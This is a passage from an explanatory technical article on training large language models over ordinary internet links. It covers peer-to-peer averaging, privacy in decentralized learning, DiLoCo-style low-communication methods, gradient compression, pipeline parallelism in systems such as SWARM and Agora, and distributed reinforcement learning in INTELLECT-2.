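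Peer-to-peer exchange still works well over a bad link, though. In a test on eight GPUs, the researchers slowed the links between two groups of nodes to 100 megabits per second for five minutes. Synchronized training completed few of its updates, while SPICE, the peer-to-peer method, kept about two-thirds of its normal speed. When nodes stopped waiting for late messages after a deadline, SPICE kept 86% of its speed, and each node used an average of 2.5 of the four messages it had requested.

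### Finding peers and averaging in groups

Without a server, peers still need to find one another and track how far training has progressed. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) uses a distributed hash table, a directory that the peers store among themselves. In a typical design, software turns the name of each record into a long number, and the peers whose ID numbers are closest to it store the record. To look up a record, a peer contacts those on its own list whose numbers are closest, and they refer it to closer ones until it reaches a peer that holds the record. Because several peers store each record, the directory keeps working when some of them leave.

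In Diskin and colleagues' system, peers use the directory to count the gradients computed so far, form groups for averaging and check which training step the run has reached. A peer that has fallen behind downloads the current parameters from another peer. Many home computers can't accept incoming connections because they are behind a router, so other peers help them open a direct connection or relay their traffic.

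The system still depends on a few "backbone" peers with stable connections, which admit new peers and save copies of the model. At least one of them must always be online. This dependence is a limited form of what Kryś and colleagues call operational centralization.

Averaging over the whole network is fragile when volunteers come and go. Diskin and colleagues found that with several hundred volunteers, most rounds included at least one participant with network trouble, which was enough to spoil a single global average. They therefore used a method from *Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021), in which nodes average within small groups and then form new groups.

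Four nodes holding 8, 0, 0 and 0 can average their values in pairs. The first node averages with the second and the third with the fourth, giving 4, 4, 0 and 0. Then the first averages with the third and the second with the fourth, and all four hold 2. With 100 nodes in a 10-by-10 grid, averaging along the rows and then along the columns gives the exact average in two rounds. In general, $n$ nodes in groups of $m$ need $\log_m n$ rounds. A node that fails disrupts only its own group in that round. The result is then no longer exact, but further rounds bring it closer to the average. Ryabinin and colleagues report that their method trained an image classifier 1.3 times as fast as competing gossip methods.

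Diskin and colleagues tested their system by training a Bengali language model on 16 rented cloud GPUs and 91 devices contributed by 40 volunteers. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as on eight datacenter GPUs. The model had only about 17 million parameters, so its updates were small enough for home connections.

### Does removing the server protect privacy?

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, argue that peer-to-peer learning tends to weaken privacy. Supporters often argue that it protects privacy because no server collects everyone's updates. But each node sends its own model to its neighbors, so any neighbor may learn things that only the server could learn in federated learning, where the other participants normally see only the combined model.

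Both sparse and dense networks can expose information about a node's data. With few links, each node's model stays close to its own data and reveals more about it. In a chain of five nodes that weight all the models they receive equally, the second node's update reaches the first with a weight of 1/2, and the fifth node's arrives with a weight of 1/54. Adding links makes these weights more even, but it also lets each participant see more updates and compare them to isolate what one node contributed. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a participant with enough links can recover another's gradient and reconstruct training images from it, as a server that inspects the updates it receives could. By sending dishonest updates, such a participant can also take control of another node's model.

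The usual privacy defenses are harder to apply without a server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warned that adding noise at each node often makes the model much less useful. It also warned that secure aggregation, which hides individual updates inside a total, does not fit easily into fully decentralized training. Pasquini and colleagues found that secure aggregation could match the privacy of federated learning only if every node was linked to every other, which gives up the savings in communication. Even then, someone who controls two nodes may be able to work out an individual update by comparing their totals.

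Two later papers defend the peer-to-peer approach. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) examines methods in which nodes reveal differences between successive gradients, and sums over the network, instead of the gradients themselves. It proves that these methods lose no more privacy than federated learning in which the server sees each gradient. In its tests, the methods had a privacy advantage for deep neural networks but not for simpler models.

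Ji and colleagues replied to Pasquini and colleagues. They measured how much information an observer gets about a node's gradient, averaged over the network. The most information leaks when a server sees individual updates, and the least when a trustworthy server uses secure aggregation. Peer-to-peer learning falls in between. The order was the same when they tried to reconstruct images from the gradients of ten clients. They also criticized the earlier paper for assuming an honest server and for relying on an unreliable test of whether an example was in the training data.

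The criticism is only partly fair, because Pasquini and colleagues also compared their attackers with a dishonest server. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who is watching and how many nodes they can reach. In a fixed ring of 100 nodes, each participant receives updates from 2 of the 99 others, so by Ji and colleagues' measure it learns about 2% of what an unprotected server would. But the ring has 100 possible observers instead of one, and an attacker who can choose its neighbors can reach many more nodes.

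Pairing nodes at random each round helps them agree quickly, but it also weakens this protection because each node shares its model with many more nodes. After 100 rounds in a 100-node network, a node has exchanged models with about 64% of the others.

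## How can ordinary internet links carry the training of a large language model?

With ordinary data parallelism, nodes on home connections can synchronize at most about 600 million parameters in ten minutes, as Epoch AI found. The limit comes from a short formula. Suppose nodes have $T$ seconds to exchange gradients over links that carry $B$ bits per second, with $b$ bits for each number. An all-reduce sends each number about twice, so the largest model the nodes can keep synchronized has

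$$N = \frac{B\,T}{2b}$$

parameters, or 560 million at 60 megabits per second and 32 bits per number. Covenant-72B has about 130 times as many parameters, and its participants trained it with uploads of at most 110 megabits per second.

Nodes can reduce the data they send over internet links by exchanging it less often, using fewer bits for each number, or leaving out most of the numbers. They can also keep training while their messages are in transit.

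### Exchanging less often

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is the basis of most internet training today. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to language models. One round with $n$ nodes works like this:

1. All nodes start from the same shared parameters $\theta$.
2. Node $i$ trains alone for $H$ steps on its own share of the data and ends at $\theta_i$.
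3. It computes its pseudo-gradient, $\Delta_i = \theta - \theta_i$.
4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients, through an all-reduce or a server, to get $\bar\Delta$.
5. Every node makes the same "outer update" to the shared parameters, and the next round begins.

The local steps use AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, which scales each parameter's steps according to its recent gradients. AdamW's records stay on the node, so they add nothing to the messages. The outer update uses momentum:

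$$m_{\text{new}} = \beta m + \bar\Delta, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\bar\Delta + \beta m_{\text{new}})$$

Here $m$ is a decaying sum of earlier pseudo-gradients, $\beta$ sets how slowly it decays, and $\alpha$ is the outer learning rate. With $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, the update is plain federated averaging.

Suppose a parameter starts at 10.0 and two nodes end the round at 9.6 and 9.2. The average pseudo-gradient is 0.6, and plain averaging would move the parameter to 9.4. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, the first outer update moves it only to 9.54. If later rounds keep producing 0.6, momentum builds until each update moves the parameter by 2.4, four times as far as plain averaging. If the pseudo-gradient instead alternates between 0.6 and −0.6, the size of each update settles at about 0.35. The method therefore takes larger steps when successive rounds push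 the parameter in the same direction than when they push it back and forth.

Douillard and colleagues ran their main test on a model with 150 million parameters. They trained it normally for 24,000 steps, then for another 64,000 with DiLoCo on eight nodes that synchronized every 500 steps, or 128 times in all. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism using the same amount of data and compute. One machine that made eight times as many updates in sequence did better still, reaching 14.72, but would have taken eight times as long.

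Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9% in these tests. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which targets public internet links and uses quite different settings, reports a much larger increase. With eight nodes on 100-megabit connections, exchanging every 100 steps kept the chips busy 36% of the time and gave a perplexity of 18.65. Exchanging every 1,000 steps kept them busy 85% of the time but raised perplexity to 28.17.

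Longer intervals between exchanges may be enough for links between datacenters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. To keep the chips busy half the time, ordinary training needed 324 gigabits per second between sites, while DiLoCo with 300 local steps between exchanges needed 1.7. Over home connections, exchanging every 500 steps would reduce Epoch AI's figure for training DeepSeek-V3 from 5,000 years to about ten. That is still too long to be useful, so the messages have to shrink too.

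### Fewer bits for each number

Quantization means rounding numbers so that each takes fewer bits to send. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits per number. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, used 4, with one bit for the sign and three for the size. Each available size is double the one before, so a value of 5 is sent as 4. The receiving nodes add up the rounded values at 32-bit precision. The paper's tests, on models of up to a billion parameters, showed no loss of quality.

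Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, cut each value sent to 2 bits. Their method, SparseLoCo, sorts these values into four bins and sends only each value's bin number, along with a short table of the average value in each bin. A 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.70 with 2 bits, the same as with 32. With 1 bit, the run failed, with a loss of 4.79.

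### Sending only the largest changes

Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, as SPICE does. In top-$k$ sparsification, a node sends the $k$ values furthest from zero, along with their positions. In the Streaming DiLoCo tests, this hurt the model much more than rounding did. A likely reason is that many small changes in the same direction add up to a large one, which is lost if the node drops each of them.

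Error feedback, the name for the record of unsent changes that SPICE also keeps, solves this problem. In SparseLoCo, which Covenant-72B used, node $i$ adds its record $e_i$ to the next pseudo-gradient, and Lidin and colleagues give the message and the new record as

$$\hat\Delta_i = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(\beta e_i + \Delta_i)\big), \qquad e_i^{\text{new}} = \beta e_i + \Delta_i - \hat\Delta_i$$

where $Q$ is the rounding to 2 bits. All nodes then apply the average of the messages:

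$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \hat\Delta_i$$

For example, a node has three parameters and may send one value per round. Its pseudo-gradient is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) every time, and $\beta$ is 0.95, so its record of unsent changes shrinks by 5% each round before the new changes are added. This example ignores rounding. In round one the node sends the 0.5 and records (0, 0.3, 0.1). In round two its totals are 0.5, 0.585 and 0.195, so it sends the second value. It first sends the third value in round eight, when that total reaches 0.67 and is the largest. Without the record, the node would have sent the first parameter's change every time. A little information is still lost, because eight changes of 0.1 add up to 0.8, but the shrinking record reduces the total to 0.67.

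Error feedback also replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum. Both keep a fading total of past changes, and Sarfi and colleagues found that combining them under heavy sparsification made training much worse, so they dropped the momentum. Removing it from ordinary DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87, but SparseLoCo reached 2.70 while sending about 3% of the values. Sending the same number of values chosen at random gave a loss of 2.98.

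DeMo, a method from the startup Nous Research, also sends the largest changes and saves the rest for later, but its nodes exchange data after every step. Each node applies a discrete cosine transform, a technique used in image compression, to small chunks of its accumulated changes and sends the strongest components. After combining the messages, the nodes use only the sign of each result, moving every parameter up or down by the same amount. Nous used DeMo to train its 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience.

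Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on the 512-million-parameter model with eight nodes and 10 billion tokens. Each total below is the size of one node's message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Message size | Exchanges | Total per node | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8 bits | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
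| DeMo, 0.8% of values | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

In its developers' own tests, which used a small model, SparseLoCo sent nearly 900 times less data than ordinary training and reached almost the same loss.

### What Covenant-72B's participants sent

Covenant-72B's software cut the parameters into chunks of 4,096 and sent 64 values from each. A position within a chunk takes 12 bits, because $2^{12} = 4096$, and the value takes 2 more. That gives

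$$\frac{64\times(12+2)}{4096} \approx 0.22\ \text{bits per parameter},$$

about 146 times less than 32 bits. For 72.7 billion parameters, one upload is about 2 gigabytes. At 100 megabits per second it takes 2 minutes 39 seconds, whereas the full pseudo-gradient at 32 bits would take six and a half hours. Nodes also exchanged only once every 30 steps, so they uploaded about 4,400 times less than if they had sent a 32-bit gradient after every step.

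This method's weak point is the amount each node must download. Because nodes choose different positions to send, each one downloads every other node's message and does the averaging itself. With 20 nodes, that means 19 downloads totaling 38 gigabytes, which take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The amount each node receives grows in proportion to the number of nodes, whereas in a ring all-reduce it hardly grows. Above about 290 nodes, each would download more than in an all-reduce without compression. A server could add the messages together and send out one combined update, but the system would then have a central server again.

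Lidin and colleagues report that a round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication on average, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. They say each node's connection was limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with those limits, since a 2-gigabyte upload alone should take 145 seconds. If uploads and downloads had taken their full calculated time, one after the other, the chips would have been busy about 60% of the time, which would still be workable.

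Exchanging less often also makes it harder to send few values, because a longer stretch of local training changes more parameters in ways that matter. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests with eight nodes, sending 3% of the values worked best when nodes exchanged every 15 steps. When they exchanged every 100 steps, sending 25% worked best, and sending 3% gave a higher loss than DiLoCo.

Covenant-72B sent 1.6% every 30 steps. In the small-scale tests with 16 nodes, sending 1.6% every 15 steps gave a loss of 2.76, and every 50 steps gave 2.92, compared with 2.69 for synchronized training. Nobody trained a synchronized copy of Covenant-72B, so how much this raised its loss is unknown, though its benchmark scores are close to those of some older datacenter models of similar size.

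### Training while messages travel

In DiLoCo, nodes send nothing for a long time and then send the whole model at once while their chips sit idle. Streaming DiLoCo instead divides the model's layers into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With two fragments and $H = 100$, nodes exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still gets 100 local steps between exchanges. For a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, the largest burst of traffic is an eighth as big as in DiLoCo.

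Nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, each node blends it with its own newer version, for example in equal parts. Douillard and colleagues found that delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. They recommend at most five steps because longer delays save little more time.

Researchers tested the full method, including 4-bit messages, by training a billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with two nodes that exchanged each fragment of the model every 100 steps. The nodes exchanged 11 terabytes, while ordinary data parallelism needed 4,418 terabytes to train a model to the same loss of 2.45. On a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, training would take 8.75 hours with this method and 1,097 hours with data parallelism. On an infinitely fast connection, it would take 6.75 hours.

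In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep chips busy 95% of the time. The requirement barely rises with model size because a larger model's training steps take longer, which leaves more time to send its messages. Even 1 gigabit per second is far more than a typical home connection can upload. Sarfi and colleagues combined streaming with SparseLoCo on a billion-parameter model and cut the largest burst of data from 35 megabytes to 12 with no change in loss.

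### When a site is slow or fails

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every node to keep pace, so one broken machine can hold up all the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. In their design, each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model and never waits for the others. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments of the model from the learners, combines them and sends back the result.

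The syncer can go ahead with as few as one learner. If it has time to spare before the update is due, it waits briefly for more. It gives each learner a weight of

$$w = \text{tokens}\times\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}},$$

counted since that learner's last update. A learner that completes half as many steps of the usual size gets half the weight, and one that completes the usual number of steps with half the data in each gets a quarter. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current state from another and rejoins.

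The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism, even with software that drops failed machines and continues. The researchers then trained a real 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens under the simulated failures. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on vision benchmarks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for ordinary training under the same failures. Without simulated failures, the method also matched ordinary training at 9 billion parameters.

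The 88% comes from a model of chip failures, because the real hardware had only thousands of chips. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence because they come from models trained through those interruptions.

Another test mixed two types of Google chip, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the system did useful work 84% of the time. When it waited for none, this rose to 100%, but the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Adding the brief wait raised the score to 55.3 and kept the chips fully busy. The team also cut training time by 38% by increasing the number of learners from 4 to as many as 16 whenever spare chips were available.

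This suits a company with several datacenters, which owns all the learners and can run the syncer on reliable machines. It would be less useful for a run among strangers, because the syncer tolerates learners that fail but has no defense against learners that send false updates.

### What the savings cost

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size. Charles and colleagues fitted several for DiLoCo. They tuned models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with 1, 2, 4 and 8 nodes exchanging updates every 30 steps, then used the results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table compares DiLoCo's loss with that of ordinary data parallelism.

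| Parameters | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

DiLoCo does slightly better than ordinary training even when it runs on a single node, where it saves no communication. The outer momentum is useful in itself, and a company with one datacenter could use it too. Comparing DiLoCo with ordinary training therefore understates how much splitting the work reduces performance.

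The penalty shrinks as models grow, but it may not vanish. Charles and colleagues' separate formula for four nodes implies that DiLoCo would match ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters and be 0.35% better at 10 billion. Instead, it was about 0.3% worse at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion. Their formula for two nodes was much more accurate. The gaps are small, and the two largest models used predicted settings instead of tuned ones, so these results cast doubt on the four-node formula but don't refute it.

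One formula covers model size $N$ and the number of nodes $n$ together:

$$L \approx 19.2\,N^{-0.0985}\,n^{0.0116}$$

Doubling the number of nodes raises the loss by 0.8%. Because loss falls slowly as models grow, making up for that increase takes a model 8.5% larger, which requires 18% more training compute if the training data grow in proportion. By this formula, going from one node to eight takes 63% more compute. Epoch AI's estimate from the same paper is 50%.

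Epoch AI extends its estimate to 10,000 nodes by assuming another 50% for every eightfold increase, and gets six times the compute of centralized training. The formula above gives nearly nine. Epoch AI calls its own figure naive, and there are good reasons to distrust both. Among the four formulas that Charles and colleagues tried, the best at predicting results they had held back was

$$L \approx A\,N^{a + bn} + C$$

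where $A$, $C$, $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. Since loss rises with the number of nodes, $b$ must be positive, and with enough nodes the whole exponent turns positive too. Larger models would then be worse than small ones. That is absurd, so a formula that works well up to eight nodes can't hold for thousands. Charles and colleagues leave the right form as an open problem.

Tests with more nodes suggest that the penalty grows faster than the joint formula predicts. The formula implies a 1.6% rise in loss from 8 nodes to 32, but in Sarfi and colleagues' tests on the 512-million-parameter model, DiLoCo's loss rose by 2.2% with 15 steps between exchanges and by 4.3% with 50. SparseLoCo did better at 50 steps, but its best loss with 32 nodes was 2.88, against 2.69 for synchronized training.

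The original DiLoCo tests used up to 64 nodes. Each node added computing power, so 64 nodes did eight times as much work as 8, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. Better ways of combining the nodes' updates might help. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explores this on the grounds that DiLoCo's "communication savings come at the cost of aggregation quality".

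All these formulas use the number of separately trained copies of the model, regardless of how many chips each copy uses. A company that links ten datacenters needs only about ten copies, close to the range researchers have tested. If 10,000 volunteers each trained a copy, the run would have more than 150 times as many copies as the largest of these tests.

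## How can small machines help train a model that none of them can hold?

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo reduce how much data nodes send, but every node still has to hold and train the whole model. Hugging Face's estimate works out to 16 bytes of training memory per parameter, which covers the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. At that rate, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters. An 8.6-billion-parameter model needs about 138 gigabytes and Covenant-72B needs about 1,160, so a faster home connection alone wouldn't let such a card help train either one.

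A machine too small to hold a whole model can hold a few of its layers, hold a few experts of a mixture-of-experts model, or generate practice answers for a model that bigger machines update. Splitting the layers also leaves fewer copies of the model to keep in agreement. If each of 112 nodes holds a seventh of the layers, there are 16 copies instead of the 112 there would be if each node trained a whole model.

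### Passing work down a pipeline

In pipeline parallelism, each node holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. During the forward pass, a stage sends its results, called activations, to the next stage as one vector (a list of numbers) per token. During the backward pass, the receiving stage sends back the gradient of the error with respect to those activations. The parameters and their gradients stay on the node.

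Activations have to cross every boundary for every batch, so nodes can't go hundreds of steps between transfers as they do in DiLoCo. In Pluralis-8B, the activations for a text of 4,096 tokens, with 5,120 numbers per token, take up 671 megabits at 32 bits per number. At 200 megabits per second, the minimum download speed for joining that run, one transfer would take 3.4 seconds. Contributors' nodes typically took only 0.28 seconds to compute, so they would have been idle more than 90% of the time.

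The problem eases as layers get wider. Suppose a stage multiplies an $n \times n$ table of data by an $n \times n$ table of parameters and sends on the result. It does about $n^3$ multiplications but sends only $n^2$ numbers. With $n = 1{,}000$, the stage does a billion multiplications and sends a million numbers. With $n = 2{,}000$, it does eight billion and sends four million, which is twice as much computing for each number sent. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) call this the square-cube law in *SWARM Parallelism*.

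They measured the effect on V100s, an older datacenter GPU, with 500-megabit connections. The table shows the share of time the GPUs spent computing.

| Layer width | No added delay | 100-millisecond round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 18% | 3% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| 12,288 (as in GPT-3) | 82% | 60% |

Faster chips lose some of this advantage, because they finish computing sooner and then wait longer. Very wide layers also bring back the memory problem. One layer as wide as GPT-3's has about 1.8 billion parameters, which take up 29 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. A node can avoid this by storing the optimizer's records in its ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card.

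SWARM also handles unreliable nodes. Several nodes serve each stage, and routing programs give more work to the faster ones. If a node fails, the batch goes to another node with the same layers. Every five minutes, nodes can move from an underused stage to an overloaded one. In a simulation based on a 32-hour record of cloud machines joining and leaving, the pipeline ran at 89% of its best possible speed in the final hour with this rebalancing and 45% without it.

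In the main test, 400 low-powered cloud GPUs took about four weeks to train a model that learned about as well as one trained conventionally on 128 much stronger GPUs. The model used each set of layer parameters 16 times, so it had only a billion parameters but needed as much computing as a 13-billion-parameter model. In a speed test on the same GPUs, the pipeline ran at 92% of its speed without network communication when layers were reused, compared with 46% for ordinary layers.

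### Compressing activations without losing anything

The compression methods that work for gradients work badly for activations. If a node leaves something out of a gradient, it can send it later using error feedback. But an inaccurate activation goes straight into the next layer, and the errors can grow as they pass through the model. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) tried to shrink activations a hundredfold by sending only the largest values or a rough approximation, and the model failed to learn.

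Their own method, the subspace network, changes the model so that its activations can be compressed exactly. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token. A subspace network restricts all these outputs to combinations of the same few directions, for example 40 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Every node has a copy of the directions, so a stage needs to send only 40 numbers per token.

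The running vector also has a part that depends only on the token and its position, which the receiver can look up for itself. If $X$ is the activations, $P$ this known part and $U$ the table of shared directions, the sender computes $C$ and the receiver recovers $X$:

$$C = (X-P)\,U, \qquad X = C\,U^{\top} + P$$

For example, suppose each vector has two numbers and the only allowed direction is (0.6, 0.8). The layers' outputs add up to (3, 4), which is five times that direction, and the known part is (1, −2), so the activation is (4, 2). The sender subtracts the known part and sends only the number 5. The receiver multiplies the direction by 5, adds (1, −2) and gets exactly (4, 2). The same method can compress gradients, because earlier layers can change their outputs only along the shared directions.

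Ramasinghe and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on GPUs in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia, with connections as slow as 60 megabits per second. The model trained as fast as it did in one cloud region, and 13 times as fast as it did without compression. In a longer test, a 640-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.53, compared with 12.61 for an ordinary model.

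The compression loses nothing, but the restriction could still make the model worse, because its layers can write to only about 1% of the dimensions. The 640-million-parameter test is reassuring. Pluralis-8B was much larger and trained for much longer, but its loss curve doesn't show whether the restriction made it worse, because Pluralis compared it with a reference model that had the same restriction.

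### How Agora trains with nodes that come and go

Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, combines subspace compression with routing similar to SWARM's. Avraham and colleagues divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages, with six layers each in the first and last stages and four in each of the others. A worker is a GPU node that holds one stage. A trainer is a program that holds no parameters, needs no GPU and guides one text at a time through the pipeline.

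The trainer sends the text to a first-stage worker, receives the activations and forwards them to a second-stage worker, and so on until the last stage computes the error. The trainer then passes the gradients back through the same workers in reverse order. Because the trainer keeps the activations, workers don't have to store them between the forward and backward passes, which makes them easier to replace. If a worker stops responding, the trainer chooses another from the same stage and avoids the failed one for a while.

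The run used 745 trainers at once to keep the workers busy. With the activations compressed, contributors' nodes waited a median of 0.14 seconds for data, about half as long as they spent computing. Bandwidth above the required minimum made no difference to how much work a node completed. Delay seemed to matter more. Nodes with the shortest round trips completed 98 batches a minute and those with the longest completed 58, though the two groups also had different GPUs. A model with more stages would need more round trips, since every text returns to its trainer between stages.

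Contributors could serve only the five middle stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last on its own machines. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

Workers in the same stage have copies of the same layers and must keep them similar. Each worker updates its own copy, and every 20 updates they average a different 5% of the parameters, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 updates. For one layer, this cuts each message from about 10 gigabits to 0.5 gigabits. Only Pluralis's nodes compute the averages, because a contributor that left halfway through would spoil part of the round for everyone.

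The workers keep training while the averaging runs in the background, so their parameters have changed by the time the result arrives. Agora therefore adds the difference between the average $\bar\theta$ and the value the worker sent, $\theta_{\text{sent}}$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{now}} + (\bar\theta - \theta_{\text{sent}})$$

Suppose a worker sends a parameter value of 1.0 for averaging, and local training moves the parameter to 1.1 before the average of 1.2 comes back. Overwriting the parameter with 1.2 would erase the local progress, whereas this rule gives 1.3.

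Because the copies differ slightly between averaging steps, the backward pass has to return to the worker that did the forward pass. In a test with a billion-parameter model, choosing a random worker for the backward pass raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps.

A new worker's copy of the parameters is usually out of date by the time it has finished downloading. For its first 400 steps, the worker only receives averages. For the next 100, it also processes texts, which brings its optimizer's records up to date, but its parameters still don't count toward the average.

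### How much inequality and failure the method tolerates

Avraham and colleagues tested Agora's limits on a billion-parameter model with four stages and up to 16 workers in each. To imitate unequal hardware, they slowed the connections of identical GPUs until some workers processed ten times as much as others. The loss stayed close to that of a run with equal workers. This is good evidence that the training method can handle unequal contributions, but the test didn't include different chips or amounts of memory. Pluralis-8B did use mixed GPUs, but workers also left frequently and averaging rounds failed, so the effects of these three factors are hard to separate.

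In another test, the researchers made some workers fail during averaging. Learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed a round, then recovered once the faulty ones were gone. The 85% figure is rough because it comes from a single run in which the type and frequency of failures kept changing. In Agora, a worker now shuts itself down if it fails two out of three rounds.

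### Spreading experts across nodes

A mixture-of-experts model seems well suited to small machines, because different nodes can hold different blocks of the model, called experts. A small component called the router sends each token to certain experts. If a node disappears, the router can send its tokens to other experts, probably with some loss of quality. Learning@home, which Ryabinin and Gusev proposed in 2020, trains models this way on volunteers' machines.

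The difficulty is the amount of communication. In a model with 32 such layers and two experts per token, each token is sent to an expert 64 times and back 64 times during the forward pass if all the experts are on other machines. In a seven-stage pipeline, it crosses only six boundaries between machines. The 32 layers must also run in order, so with a 50-millisecond round trip, each token is in transit for at least 1.6 seconds.

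According to Ryabinin and colleagues, Learning@home needs a connection of at least 1 gigabit per second and works only with particular model designs. To reduce communication, DeepSeek-V3's developers limited how many machines each token could be sent to, even inside a datacenter. Agora uses only pipeline and data parallelism, the two methods that Avraham and colleagues considered workable over the internet.

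### Generating attempts for reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often improve it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In GRPO, a common method, the model tries each problem several times, and training compares each score with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, each attempt's weight is its score minus the average, so a correct attempt gets 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25.

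Scattered machines can do most of this work. To generate attempts, a node needs the parameters but no gradients or optimizer records. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that reduces the memory needed from 512 gigabytes to about 64, which several consumer cards can hold. The nodes don't need to exchange anything with one another, and they mostly send back text.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model of the same name, starting from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model. At each training step, community nodes generated 4,096 attempts at mathematics and coding problems, validators checked the work, and a cluster that Prime Intellect trusted updated the model. Generating the attempts took about four times as much computing as learning from them. The team expects this ratio to rise, because harder problems need more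 attempts for each success.

In the main experiment, sending the 62-gigabyte model to all the nodes took an average of 14 minutes. The nodes then needed about 29 minutes to produce enough checked attempts, and the cluster needed 21 minutes to train the model on them. These stages would take 64 minutes per step if run one after another. The team ran them at the same time, so nodes generated attempts with a copy of the model two steps old.

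Old copies of the model do little harm because their attempts are still useful examples. A solution's correctness doesn't depend on which copy wrote it, and a slightly older copy makes attempts similar to the current one's. An old gradient in ordinary pretraining is less useful, because it was calculated for parameters that have since changed.

Attempts do become less relevant as the copies diverge. GRPO limits how far it moves the model by comparing each token's probability under the current parameters with an earlier probability:

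$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}}{\pi_{\text{earlier}}}$$

If the probability of a token in a good attempt has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, $r$ is 1.5. INTELLECT-2's settings gave no further reward for raising $r$ above 1.2. For bad attempts, the original method has no upper limit on $r$, and very large ratios destabilized training, so the team added a limit of 4. INTELLECT-2 took the earlier probability from the model at the start of each training step, not from the older copy that wrote the attempt, so the ratio didn't correct for the two-step delay.

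The evidence that the delay was harmless comes from a smaller test, in which Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps. Its scores rose as quickly as they did without any delay. The test used a context of only 2,048 tokens, much shorter than in the main run.

INTELLECT-2 improved little on QwQ-32B. In the team's tests, it scored 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics contest, up from QwQ-32B's 76.6, a gain of less than one of the contest's 30 questions. On a coding benchmark it scored 67.8, up from 66.1. It gained 0.1 points on the 2025 contest and lost 1.9 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had.

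Kryś and colleagues cite outside tests that cast doubt on even these gains. INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B in those tests, though they say the cause could be a problem with reinforcement learning in general. Nobody can tell how much the decentralized setup affected the results without a run that used the same method in one datacenter. INTELLECT-2 is much better evidence that such a system can operate than that it produces better models.

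### Keeping contributors from assembling the model

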